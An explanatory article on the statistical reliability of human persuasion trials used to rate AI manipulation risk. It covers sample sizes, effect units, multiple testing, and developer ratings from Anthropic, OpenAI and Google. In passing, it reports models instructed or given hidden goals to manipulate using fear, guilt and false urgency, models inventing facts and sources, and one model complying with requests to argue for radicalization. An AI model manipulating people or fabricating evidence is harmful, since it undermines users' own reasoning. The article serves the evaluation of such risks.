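# The statistical reliability of human trials used to rate AI persuasion risk

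## What are AI persuasion trials, and what decisions rest on them?

An AI persuasion trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much a conversation with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what people think. Researchers instruct a model to argue for a position, randomly assign volunteers to talk to it or to join a comparison group, and then ask everyone for their opinion. The result is the difference in opinion between the two groups. Political scientists ran the same kind of experiment on leaflets and doorstep canvassers long before chatbots existed, but few of those results were used to decide whether a product was safe to release.

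Developers, governments and regulators can all use this evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks that its safety rules cover. Its new tests include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still contains a separate assessment of that risk. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs very large persuasion experiments with universities, and its *How do AI models persuade?* presents the results as evidence for designing safeguards and standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

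### One trial from start to finish

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76,977 UK adults, is a good example of the typical design. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Applicants first had to pass a short writing test. Each participant then received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box.

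The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to chat with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a fixed stance or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chats could last up to ten turns, but participants could leave after two and still be paid. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Both groups rated the same statements again immediately afterwards. Depending on the study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment and before this second rating. The main results held when the researchers replaced each missing rating with that person's first rating.

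Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people take part in a trial, 200 in each group, and that both groups average 48 points beforehand. Afterwards the control group averages 50 and the group that talked to the model averages 56. The estimate of the model's effect is the difference between those two averages, 6 points. The model's group rose by 8 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because answering questions about an issue makes people think about it. Random assignment justifies subtracting those 2 points, because any differences between the groups in age, politics, stubbornness or anything else before the trial are due to chance.

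Luck can still mislead. Another draw would have put different people in each group, and the answer might have come out at 4 or at 9. The standard error expresses how large such accidents typically are. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points (roughly, the typical distance of one person's rating from the average), the standard error of the difference is

√(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 points.

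A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so here it runs from 1.1 to 10.9. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the conversation had no effect. An estimate of 6 is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.016. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the effect is zero, which matters when someone wants to use a trial to declare a model safe.

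The calculation so far leaves out the first rating, which is mainly useful for making the estimate more precise. People who favoured a policy before the chat mostly still favour it afterwards, so an analyst can predict much of each final rating from the first one and compare only the remainder. Hackenburg and colleagues make this adjustment. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the remainder has a standard deviation of 15, compared with 25 for the full ratings. The standard error then falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the interval narrows to between 3.1 and 8.9 with the same 400 people.

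### The same result in three units

Hackenburg and colleagues report percentage points on the 0–100 scale. Other researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation to compare trials that used different scales. Still others sort people into two classes, such as those above and below the midpoint, and report an odds ratio. In the invented trial, if ratings follow a bell curve, about 100 of the 200 people in the control group end above 50, compared with 119 of the 200 who talked to the model. The odds of ending above 50 are 100 to 100 in the control group and 119 to 81 in the model group. Dividing the model group's odds by the control group's gives an odds ratio of 1.47.

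| Unit | Effect | 95% interval, without adjustment for first ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the scale | 6 | 1.1 to 10.9 |
| Standard deviations | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| Odds ratio for ending above 50 | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.18 |

Six points out of a hundred sounds modest. An effect of 0.24 counts as small by psychology's usual conventions, but that label depends on how much the participants disagreed to begin with. On an issue where ratings had a standard deviation of 12, the same 6 points would be an effect of 0.5, which counts as medium. The odds ratio of 1.47 represents an increase from 100 people to 119, but it sounds the most alarming, partly because readers take it to mean 47% more people. The ratio also doesn't show the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 67% both give a ratio of about 2.

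The odds ratio in the table is also no longer statistically significant, because its interval includes 1, the value for no difference. Sorting people into two classes discards information, because a rating of 51 counts the same as a rating of 95. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, reports its results as odds ratios. One of its measures is whether a person who started on the opposite side of 50 from the model crossed to the model's side. That measure counts a move from 49 to 51 as a change but not a move from 5 to 45.

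The average in points also doesn't show how the shift was spread across people. A 6-point average shift could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 60 points, and those are very different findings for a safety rating.

### Compared with what?

Trials measure a model's effect against a comparison condition, which varies from trial to trial. The invented trial compares AI persuasion with no persuasion. This comparison helps estimate how far a model could move people who would otherwise hear no argument, and it tends to give the largest effects.

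Some trials compare the model with a human persuader. If the model does no better than a paid campaigner, the danger lies in its low cost and its reach, which a trial with one listener at a time does not measure. If it does better, people face stronger persuasion than campaigns could previously buy. Akbulut and colleagues cite work in which models were more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed.

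A static text is a comparison that falls between no message and a human opponent, and using it changes the measured effect of a chat a lot. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points against the control group, but by only 3.6 points against people who had read a 200-word message written by the same model. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided arguments on flip cards, so their odds ratios measure the effect of a chat relative to reading a slanted text. In their health studies, people who talked to a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate were less likely to harden their view than people who read the cards. This doesn't show that the chats had no influence, because the health cards, which took the form of reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive themselves.

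The remaining comparison is between a new model and an older one, which developers need to judge whether a release makes matters worse. With thousands of participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11.8 points for the March 2025 version and 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The invented trial could include a third group of 200 people who talk to an older model and end at 54, 4 points above the control group. Both models would comfortably beat the control group, but the difference between them would be just 2 points, with an adjusted interval from −0.9 to 4.9. A report of "no significant uplift over the previous model" would be accurate, but the new model's advantage could still be almost 5 points, more than the older model's whole estimated effect.

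Developers do use this comparison. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) rated that model as better than a baseline without generative AI but not significantly better than earlier models. A finding of no significant improvement over earlier models is weak reassurance on its own, because the point of comparison changes with every release. Five successive models could each gain 2 points on the last without any single trial detecting it, and the fifth would be 10 points above the starting point. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, avoids this problem on paper by defining additional harm from misuse relative to a world without generative AI.

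### Persuasion and manipulation, success and attempts

None of these comparisons shows whether the influence was objectionable. *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) points out that chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and a trial would record that as persuasion too. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one part of persuasion. Manipulation gets around the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a health chatbot that supplies facts for a good decision with one that frightens the user into a bad decision.

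Real conversations are harder to classify. The most effective instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues tried told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. But under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A listener who weighs such evidence carefully is reasoning well from partly false claims, and the rating will not show this.

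Akbulut and colleagues measure efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is whether a model's attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour, such as whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment. They call it persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because the change may come from honest arguments as well as from tricks. Propensity is how often the model makes manipulative attempts. To measure it, they had another language model search the transcripts of their public-policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

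One set of instructions produced more than three times as many manipulative responses as the other, but the researchers found no significant difference in outcomes between the two on those policy questions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change toward the model's position, although the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, and a model may appeal to guilt because a conversation is already going badly. Counting manipulative tactics cannot replace a trial that measures their effects on people.

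Conversely, a model's propensity to attempt persuasion doesn't show whether it would succeed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for things like radicalization, but not whether anyone would believe the arguments. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

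### Thresholds and the two ways to get a rating wrong

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company labels exploratory, covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't specify an effect size, such as a number of points or an odds ratio, so someone has to judge what trial result would meet it. Google also sets a slightly lower alert threshold to flag models that may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the capability threshold and plans a response, which may be new safeguards or, if the danger still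 looks distant, a change to the alert threshold. A model that reaches the capability threshold needs a safety case before external release, which is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

If a developer rates a dangerous model safe, it releases the model without the safeguards it needs, and people may use it to manipulate others before anyone notices. Rating a harmless model dangerous wastes money, delays release and may block useful persuasion along with the harmful kind. Google takes this second error seriously. It argues that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society has its own defences, and it treats both points as reasons against security measures that would substantially hold back innovation.

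The invented trial shows the trade-off between missing a dangerous model and flagging a harmless one. Suppose that a true effect of 8 points or more would make a model dangerous, and that the adjusted standard error is 1.5. If the developer flags a model only when the estimate exceeds 8, it has a 37% chance of missing a dangerous model with a true effect of 8.5 and a 25% chance of flagging a harmless one with a true effect of 7. Lowering the threshold to 6 cuts the chance of missing the dangerous model to 5% but raises the chance of flagging the harmless one to 75%. A smaller standard error reduces both chances, at least when the threshold stays at 8.

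A model's rating also depends on how the developer treats uncertain results. Under a cautious rule in Google's 2025 report, the company treats a model as having reached a capability threshold, and applies safeguards, if the evidence cannot rule that out. Applied literally, the rule would require safeguards for the model in the invented trial, whose estimate is 6, because its interval extends to 8.9, above the threshold of 8. To avoid safeguards, the model would need an estimate below about 5, or about 3 with the cruder standard error of 2.5. This rule gives a developer who wants a clean rating a reason to run a large trial. A developer who accepts "no significant difference from the last model" as a pass has the opposite incentive, because a smaller trial is less likely to detect a difference.

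## How many participants does a persuasion trial need?

The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. About 40 people per group can be enough to show that a chatbot changes opinions at all. Showing that one chatbot is a single point more persuasive than another takes about 4,100 per group, and some questions that matter for safety take tens of thousands. All of these numbers come from the same formula.

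### The sample-size formula

Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that two groups have n people each, that final ratings have a standard deviation of σ, and that the true effect is δ. The standard error, calculated as in the invented trial, is then

σ√(2/n).

An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If researchers repeated the trial many times, their estimates would form a bell curve centred on δ. With δ at exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of that curve would fall short. For 80% of it to clear the line, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So δ has to equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

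n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ².

Each group needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of opinions and δ is the size of the effect the trial should detect. The 2 is there because both groups contribute random error. The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 keeps the chance of missing a real effect of size δ at 20%. More varied opinions (a larger σ) require more people. The effect δ matters most in practice because it can be very small and the formula squares it, so detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many people. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) rounds the formula to 16σ²/δ².

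A reasonable σ for political opinions on a 0–100 scale is 27 points. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six survey experiments on 13,163 US adults. In the three that compared separate groups, the unexplained spread in final ratings was equivalent to 25 to 30 points. With σ = 27, detecting an effect of 3 points takes 15.68 × 729 / 9, or about 1,270 people per group, and detecting an effect of 1 point takes about 11,400 per group.

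A trial with 80% power misses one real effect in five, which is a lot for a safety test. Raising power to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, and the 3-point trial then needs about 1,700 participants per group. At 95% power, it needs about 2,100 per group.

The same formula can be used to find a design's minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect it would detect with the chosen power. At 80% power, this is 2.8 standard errors. The invented trial with 200 people per group has a standard error of 1.5 points, so its minimum detectable effect is 4.2 points. If a new model were really 2 points more persuasive than the old one, that trial would have only a 27% chance of finding a significant difference.

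Kohavi and colleagues recommend using results from similar past experiments to help choose δ. They criticize a website test that compared square and rounded buttons over 919 visits, when detecting a 10% relative rise in clicks would have taken more than 20,000 users per version. For a safety rating, δ should be the smallest difference that would change the rating, but published trials often choose it more loosely. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the researchers planned for 500 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, and they write, "We have no scientific justification for this number." Their target is still smaller than some general advice suggests. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations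 when a field has no benchmarks. With σ = 27, that is 8 to 11 points, about the full effect of a chatbot compared with no persuasion. A trial of that size could confirm that a model persuades, but it would usually miss a difference between two models.

### What the first rating is worth

Adjusting for first ratings, which narrowed the interval in the invented trial, also reduces the number of people needed. If the two ratings correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, this factor is 0.36, so a 3-point effect needs about 460 people per group and a 1-point effect about 4,100.

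A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments with separate groups, using a first rating reduced the unexplained spread to between 13 and 21 points, which corresponds to correlations between about 0.7 and 0.9. Across all their experiments, the median reduction in standard error was 49%.

The method of adjustment also affects how many participants a trial needs. Wan (2020), in *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post design with one post-treatment measurement*, compares six methods that all estimate the same treatment effect. One simple method, subtracting each person's first rating from the final one, multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). At r = 0.8 this gives 0.40, nearly as good as the 0.36 from regression. But at r = 0.3 it gives 1.4, which is worse than ignoring the first rating. Adjustment by regression does not have this problem.

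Asking for people's opinions before the trial may shrink the measured effect, because people who have just stated an opinion may want to appear consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign of this in six studies, which led many researchers to ask first. Jordan and colleagues had much more data and found that effects were about 20% smaller when people gave a first rating (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). If the same is true of chatbot trials, a real 3-point effect would appear as 2.4 points, and detecting it would take about 710 people per group instead of 460. That is still far fewer than the 1,270 needed without a first rating, but the estimate would be too low, and adding participants would not correct it.

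*Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* adds that the expected gain in precision assumes no participants drop out because of the extra questions. At r = 0.8, asking for the first rating still improves precision unless it drives away 64% of the sample.

### Comparing two persuaders

Suppose a new model moves opinion by 10 points compared with no persuasion, and the model it replaces moves it by 9. If the analysis adjusts for participants' first ratings, about 40 people per group are enough to show that the new model persuades people. Showing that it is more persuasive than the old model requires detecting a 1-point difference, which is a tenth as large and so takes a hundred times as many people, about 4,100 per group.

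The table applies the formula to differences that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their large UK study, again with σ = 27.

| Comparison | Difference in points | People per group, final rating only | People per group, adjusted for first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical chatbot and no persuasion | 10 | 110 | 40 |
| Newer and older GPT-4o | 3.5 | 930 | 340 |
| Instruction to use facts and bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 | 2,160 | 780 |
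| Newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 1.25 | 7,300 | 2,600 |
| Personalized and unpersonalized chats | 0.43 | 61,800 | 22,300 |

The last row shows why Hackenburg and colleagues needed such a large study. They tested whether models persuade people better when given information about them, such as their first rating and the reasons for it. They estimated a benefit of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A trial with a few hundred people per group would almost certainly have reported no significant benefit from personalization, and could not have distinguished a benefit of half a point from one of 3 points.

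These figures assume that both models are in the same trial. If a developer tests each model in a separate trial with its own control group and then subtracts one effect from the other, the result includes sampling error from four group averages instead of two. The 1-point comparison then needs about 8,200 people in each of four groups, or about 33,000 in total.

It is a mistake to conclude that two models differ because one has a significant effect and the other does not. Suppose a new model beats the control group by 4 points and an old model beats it by 2.5, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the new model's effect is significant. But the gap between the models is 1.5 points, and if they share a control group its standard error is also 1.5, so the trial has not shown that they differ. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this error very common.

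A trial with several groups can have high power overall but little power to compare any particular pair. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) set a target of 731 people in five groups to give it a 95% chance of detecting some difference among the groups, given an assumed overall spread. With about 146 people per group and the assumptions used here, the minimum detectable effect between any two groups is 5.3 points, which is larger than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

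A trial comparing a model with human persuaders needs more participants when the difference between them is smaller. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a 35-person pilot to estimate baseline accuracy and then simulated the full experiment 1,000 times. The simulations assumed that the model would raise compliance by 10% and human persuaders by 5%. If the model's true advantage were half as large, the study would need about four times as many observations for the same power.

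### Interactions

To test whether personalization helps, a trial estimates the difference between results with and without it. Testing whether it helps more with one model than with another means comparing that difference across the two models, which is called an interaction. This takes four groups, because each model is tested with and without personalization.

Suppose personalization adds 2.5 points with model A and 1.5 points with model B, for an average benefit of 2 points. Detecting that average takes about 2,060 people in total after adjustment, half with personalization and half without. The interaction, which is the difference between the two benefits, is 1 point. Its standard error is twice as large for the same total sample size, because it compares averages from four quarters of the sample instead of two halves. Detecting an effect half as large with twice the standard error takes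 4² = 16 times as many people, or about 33,000.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives this rule and shows how it depends on the assumed size of the interaction. If personalization added 3 points with model A and 1 with model B, the interaction would be as large as the average benefit, and detecting it would take four times as many people. If personalization added 4 points with one model and nothing with the other, detecting the interaction would take no more people than detecting the average benefit. The fourfold figure that Kelly and colleagues give is therefore right for fairly large interactions. When the interaction is only half the average benefit, a trial with 80% power for the average benefit has only 10% power for the interaction, and the few estimates that reach significance are far too large.

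A trial seems to need fewer participants to detect an interaction if its planners assume that the interaction is large. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of voice conversations, planned on 199 people to test whether the effect of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) depended on their first opinion. The calculation assumed that this interaction was as strong as the main effects. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested informational and persuasive messages from humans and from AI, with 450 people for each combination, and based its assumption on a pretest. The pretest suggested an interaction of 0.40 scale points, not much smaller than the main effects of 0.55 and 0.65, so the planned sample had 90% power to detect it. However, a pretest can overestimate an interaction as easily as any other effect.

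### What a headline sample size hides

Any one result in a study is based on fewer people than the study recruited. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) recruited 2,361 people for its first study and 1,555 for its second. After attention checks, eligibility screening and dropouts, 1,992 and 1,216 remained, and the researchers then divided them between conditions.

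Splitting participants by country and topic leaves far fewer in each comparison. Akbulut and colleagues divided 10,101 participants among nine studies, each with two AI conditions and a control condition, for an average of about 370 people per condition. With groups of that size, the minimum detectable effect for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in half of the control group is about 10 percentage points, or an odds ratio of 1.5. A single study could easily miss a smaller effect, despite the large total sample.

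*DeliberationBench* (2026) assigns each participant one of six models, one of 12 topics, and either a discussion of the topic or a control chat about travel, which makes 144 combinations. Three quarters of participants get the discussion. If a design like this had 3,000 participants, about 31 people would discuss any given topic with any given model, and about 10 would be in the matching control group. The minimum detectable effect for that model and topic would be over 16 points. Averaging one model's effect over all 12 topics and pooling the control groups would reduce it to about 3 points. Such a trial can roughly rank models by their average effect but cannot show which model is dangerous on which topic.

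Researchers also lose power when they split a continuous scale in two. Altman and Royston (2006) note in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting a measure at its median loses as much power as discarding a third of the data. For a 3-point effect, splitting people at the midpoint raises the number of participants needed per group from 1,270 to about 2,000. Adjusting for the first rating also helps less, reducing the number to about 1,200, compared with 460 for the full scale. A measure of whether people "flipped" to the model's side can lose even more power, because people who already agreed with the model cannot flip.

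Reducing a scale to yes or no can change which persuader appears more effective. *Tailored Truths* (2025) found that static arguments by humans moved people further on average than arguments by a language model, 0.83 scale points compared with 0.72, but the model's arguments moved a larger share of people in the intended direction. The intervals were wide, so neither ranking is secure, but reporting only one of the two measures would have been misleading. Altman and Royston also warn against trying several cut-off points and keeping the one with the most convincing result, which exaggerates the effect and makes false positives much more likely. These problems don't arise when the outcome really is yes or no, such as whether someone signs a petition.

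### Topics and prompts vary too

A trial with thousands of conversations about ten political issues has a large sample of people and a small sample of issues. If the aim is to learn how persuasive a model is on political issues in general, the choice of issues is another source of chance error. When true effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of τ, and a trial covers k issues, the variance of the average effect is roughly

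2σ²(1 − r²)/n + τ²/k.

Adding participants reduces the error from sampling people, but not the error from sampling issues. Suppose two models are equally persuasive on average across all political issues, but the gap between them varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 3 points. A trial with 4,100 people per group and ten issues appears to have a standard error of 0.36 points, but the true standard error is 1.01 points because the ten issues are also a sample. About half the time, researchers who ignored this would conclude that one model is more persuasive. That conclusion might be correct for those ten issues, but it would not generalize to other issues. With 697 issues, the standard error would be 0.38 points, close to the original 0.36.

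Hackenburg and colleagues used ten issues in the first part of their study and 697 later. Many analyses allow each issue its own average level of support, which removes some noise but does not account for the possibility that a model is more persuasive on some issues than on others.

Small changes to a prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to argue, can alter the model's behaviour, so a trial that gives each model only one prompt cannot separate the model's ability from the effect of the wording. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies in each conversation. This requires no extra participants, so there is little excuse for using a single prompt in a large trial.

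### Testing many things at once

A trial with three outcomes, four subgroups and five models allows 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 tests. If no model had any effect, about three of these would be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0008, and a trial needs 2.2 times as many people to keep 80% power for each effect. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm. Researchers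 who are screening many effects and can tolerate some errors may instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant.

Correcting for multiple tests requires few extra participants if researchers plan for it and keep the number of tests small. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used a significance level of 0.025 in its power calculation to allow for Holm's method. With 1,500 people and first ratings that explained 45% of the variance, the expected power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations was 97.8%.

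Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but increase misses. If a developer planned a trial with 80% power for a single test and then applied a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests, the power of each would fall to about 30%. A long list of outcomes could therefore make a dangerous model look safe, even if the analysis were done correctly. Kelly and colleagues recommend naming one primary outcome in advance and using interaction tests for planned subgroups instead of looking for significance in each subgroup separately. They also propose a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which would further increase the number of participants needed.

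### When a small trial is enough

Small trials are much cheaper. If each participant costs $5 (an invented but plausible figure), the 80 people needed to detect a 10-point effect cost $400. The 8,200 needed to detect a 1-point gap cost $41,000, and the personalization comparison costs over $220,000. A large AI company can afford any of these trials, but a university group often can't afford the larger ones. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may be too demanding for small teams.

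Speed is a weaker reason to keep a trial small than it used to be. Fieldwork for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which had a planned sample of 1,500, took six days in July 2026. Speed still matters when participants are hard to find, when human persuaders have to be available for live conversations, or when people use a chatbot for weeks before the final measurement.

A small trial can detect a large effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people whom a chatbot steered towards leniency became more lenient by 0.83 to 1.05 standard deviations, and remained so at follow-up. Detecting a difference of 0.83 between two groups takes only about 23 people per group. But in a trial of that size, an estimate below about 0.58 standard deviations cannot be statistically significant, so significant results would look large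 even if the true effect were modest. In this study, people in the leniency condition also began with much harsher ratings than the control group (7.5 compared with 5.6), which could explain some of the change because extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average. The researchers report that further analyses excluded that explanation, but a larger trial would still be worthwhile before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

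A small trial is most useful as an early warning. With 40 people per group and adjustment for first ratings, an estimate of 10 points has an interval from about 3 to 17. That result is a good reason to run a larger trial quickly, especially if the researchers fixed the outcome and analysis in advance. An estimate of 2 points from the same trial has an interval from about −5 to 9, so a developer could not use it to rule out an effect of 8 points.

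## What did developers' own trials show about their models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published trials of how well their own models persuade people. The models could clearly change opinions, and results ranged from somewhat weaker than human persuaders to much stronger than static text. The trials provide far weaker evidence about whether a new model is more persuasive than the one before it. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested. But Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon still assesses harmful manipulation separately, so it still matters how companies turn trial results into ratings.

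### Anthropic's comparison with human writers

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared arguments by five of its Claude models with arguments by people. The study covered 28 topics on which most people were unlikely to have firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration, with two opposing claims for each. For each claim, three people each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus. The models argued for the same 56 claims under four prompts. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated the claim again. Three readers judged each argument, and 3,832 people took part.

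Anthropic found that its newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. Human arguments were the most persuasive on average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was not statistically significant. The company described Opus as "roughly as persuasive as humans".

The study could easily have missed a modest gap between Opus's arguments and human ones. If Opus wrote one argument per prompt for each claim, readers gave 672 ratings to its arguments and 504 to human ones. If individual shifts also had a standard deviation of 1 point on the seven-point scale, which is plausible because most people moved by 0 or 1, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.165 points, or nearly 3 points on a 0–100 scale. That is close to the gap that Hackenburg and colleagues later found between two versions of GPT-4o. The true minimum is probably higher,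 because ratings of the same claim tend to be similar.

The bigger problem for a safety rating is that Anthropic averaged each model's score over the four prompts. Someone who wanted to mislead voters would use the most persuasive prompt, which overall was the one that let the model invent facts and sources. The average therefore understates how persuasive a determined user could make Opus. However, the human writers were not trained persuaders, and Anthropic notes that experts might have beaten both them and Opus.

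The control condition also does little to rule out readers changing their ratings to please the researchers. Readers' ratings barely moved when they saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. But a reader who would feel silly changing that rating could still comfortably raise one on content moderation by a point. This affects the estimate of how far an argument moves people more than it affects the comparison between Opus and the human writers, since it would raise the ratings for both.

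Anthropic also tried using models in place of the human readers, but the models' ratings correlated poorly with people's, so they could not serve as a cheaper substitute for a human trial.

### OpenAI's "medium" rating for GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of persuasion risk by comparison with human persuaders. A low-risk model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a medium-risk model matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source. A high-risk model matches a "country-wide change agent". A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Under the framework, OpenAI could release models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

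OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and just above the medium threshold for text. The text trial compared articles and chats by GPT-4o with articles by professional human writers. Overall, the AI versions were not more persuasive, but they "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve". The twelve probably come from two AI formats, three issues (abortion, the minimum wage and immigration) and two political directions. The result is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say whether "exceeded" means a statistically significant advantage or just a higher average.

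Suppose it means a higher average. A model exactly as persuasive as the human writers would then come out ahead about half the time, or in 6 comparisons out of 12. The chance that it would come out ahead in 3 or fewer is

(1 + 12 + 66 + 220)/2¹² = 299/4096 = 7.3%.

On this reading, three wins are weak evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive than the human writers.

If "exceeded" means a significant advantage, an equally persuasive model would win any one comparison only 2.5% of the time, because the other half of the 5% false alarms would favour the human. The chance of three or more wins is

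1 − 0.975¹² − 12(0.025)(0.975¹¹) − 66(0.025²)(0.975¹⁰) = 0.3%.

Three wins would then be strong evidence that GPT-4o was better in at least some of the comparisons. Because it had no overall advantage, it was probably worse in others.

Both calculations assume the comparisons were independent, which they probably weren't. If GPT-4o's article and its chatbot were compared with the same human article, one weak human article could have produced two wins. But even if the two formats always won or lost together, the chance of three or more significant wins by luck would rise only to 0.9%.

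The medium rating doesn't depend entirely on those three wins, because medium meant comparable to typical human writing. A model that roughly ties with professionals fits that description even if it never beats them. OpenAI also fixed its thresholds before the trial. The rating had little practical effect, since only a high rating would have stopped the release. The benchmark for high was a country-wide change agent, which no survey trial can include as a comparison group.

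To test GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI surveyed over 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and measured their preferences between hypothetical parties. A conversation with the model moved preferences by 5.7 points, compared with 8.9 for a conversation with a person. An audio clip from the model moved them by 6.1 points, compared with 7.8 for a human clip. A week later, the model's effects were 0.8 points for conversations and −0.7 for clips, and the human effects were also below 2 points.

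These results are better evidence of low risk than the text results, because the model did worse than the human in both formats. How much better depends on the standard error. If OpenAI divided participants equally among the four kinds of message and a control group, and if ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points and a correlation of 0.8 with first ratings, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The human's 3.1-point lead in conversation would then be clear, but the 1.7-point lead in audio clips would be borderline.

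### OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework

OpenAI stopped rating models this way in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the new framework, OpenAI prioritizes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

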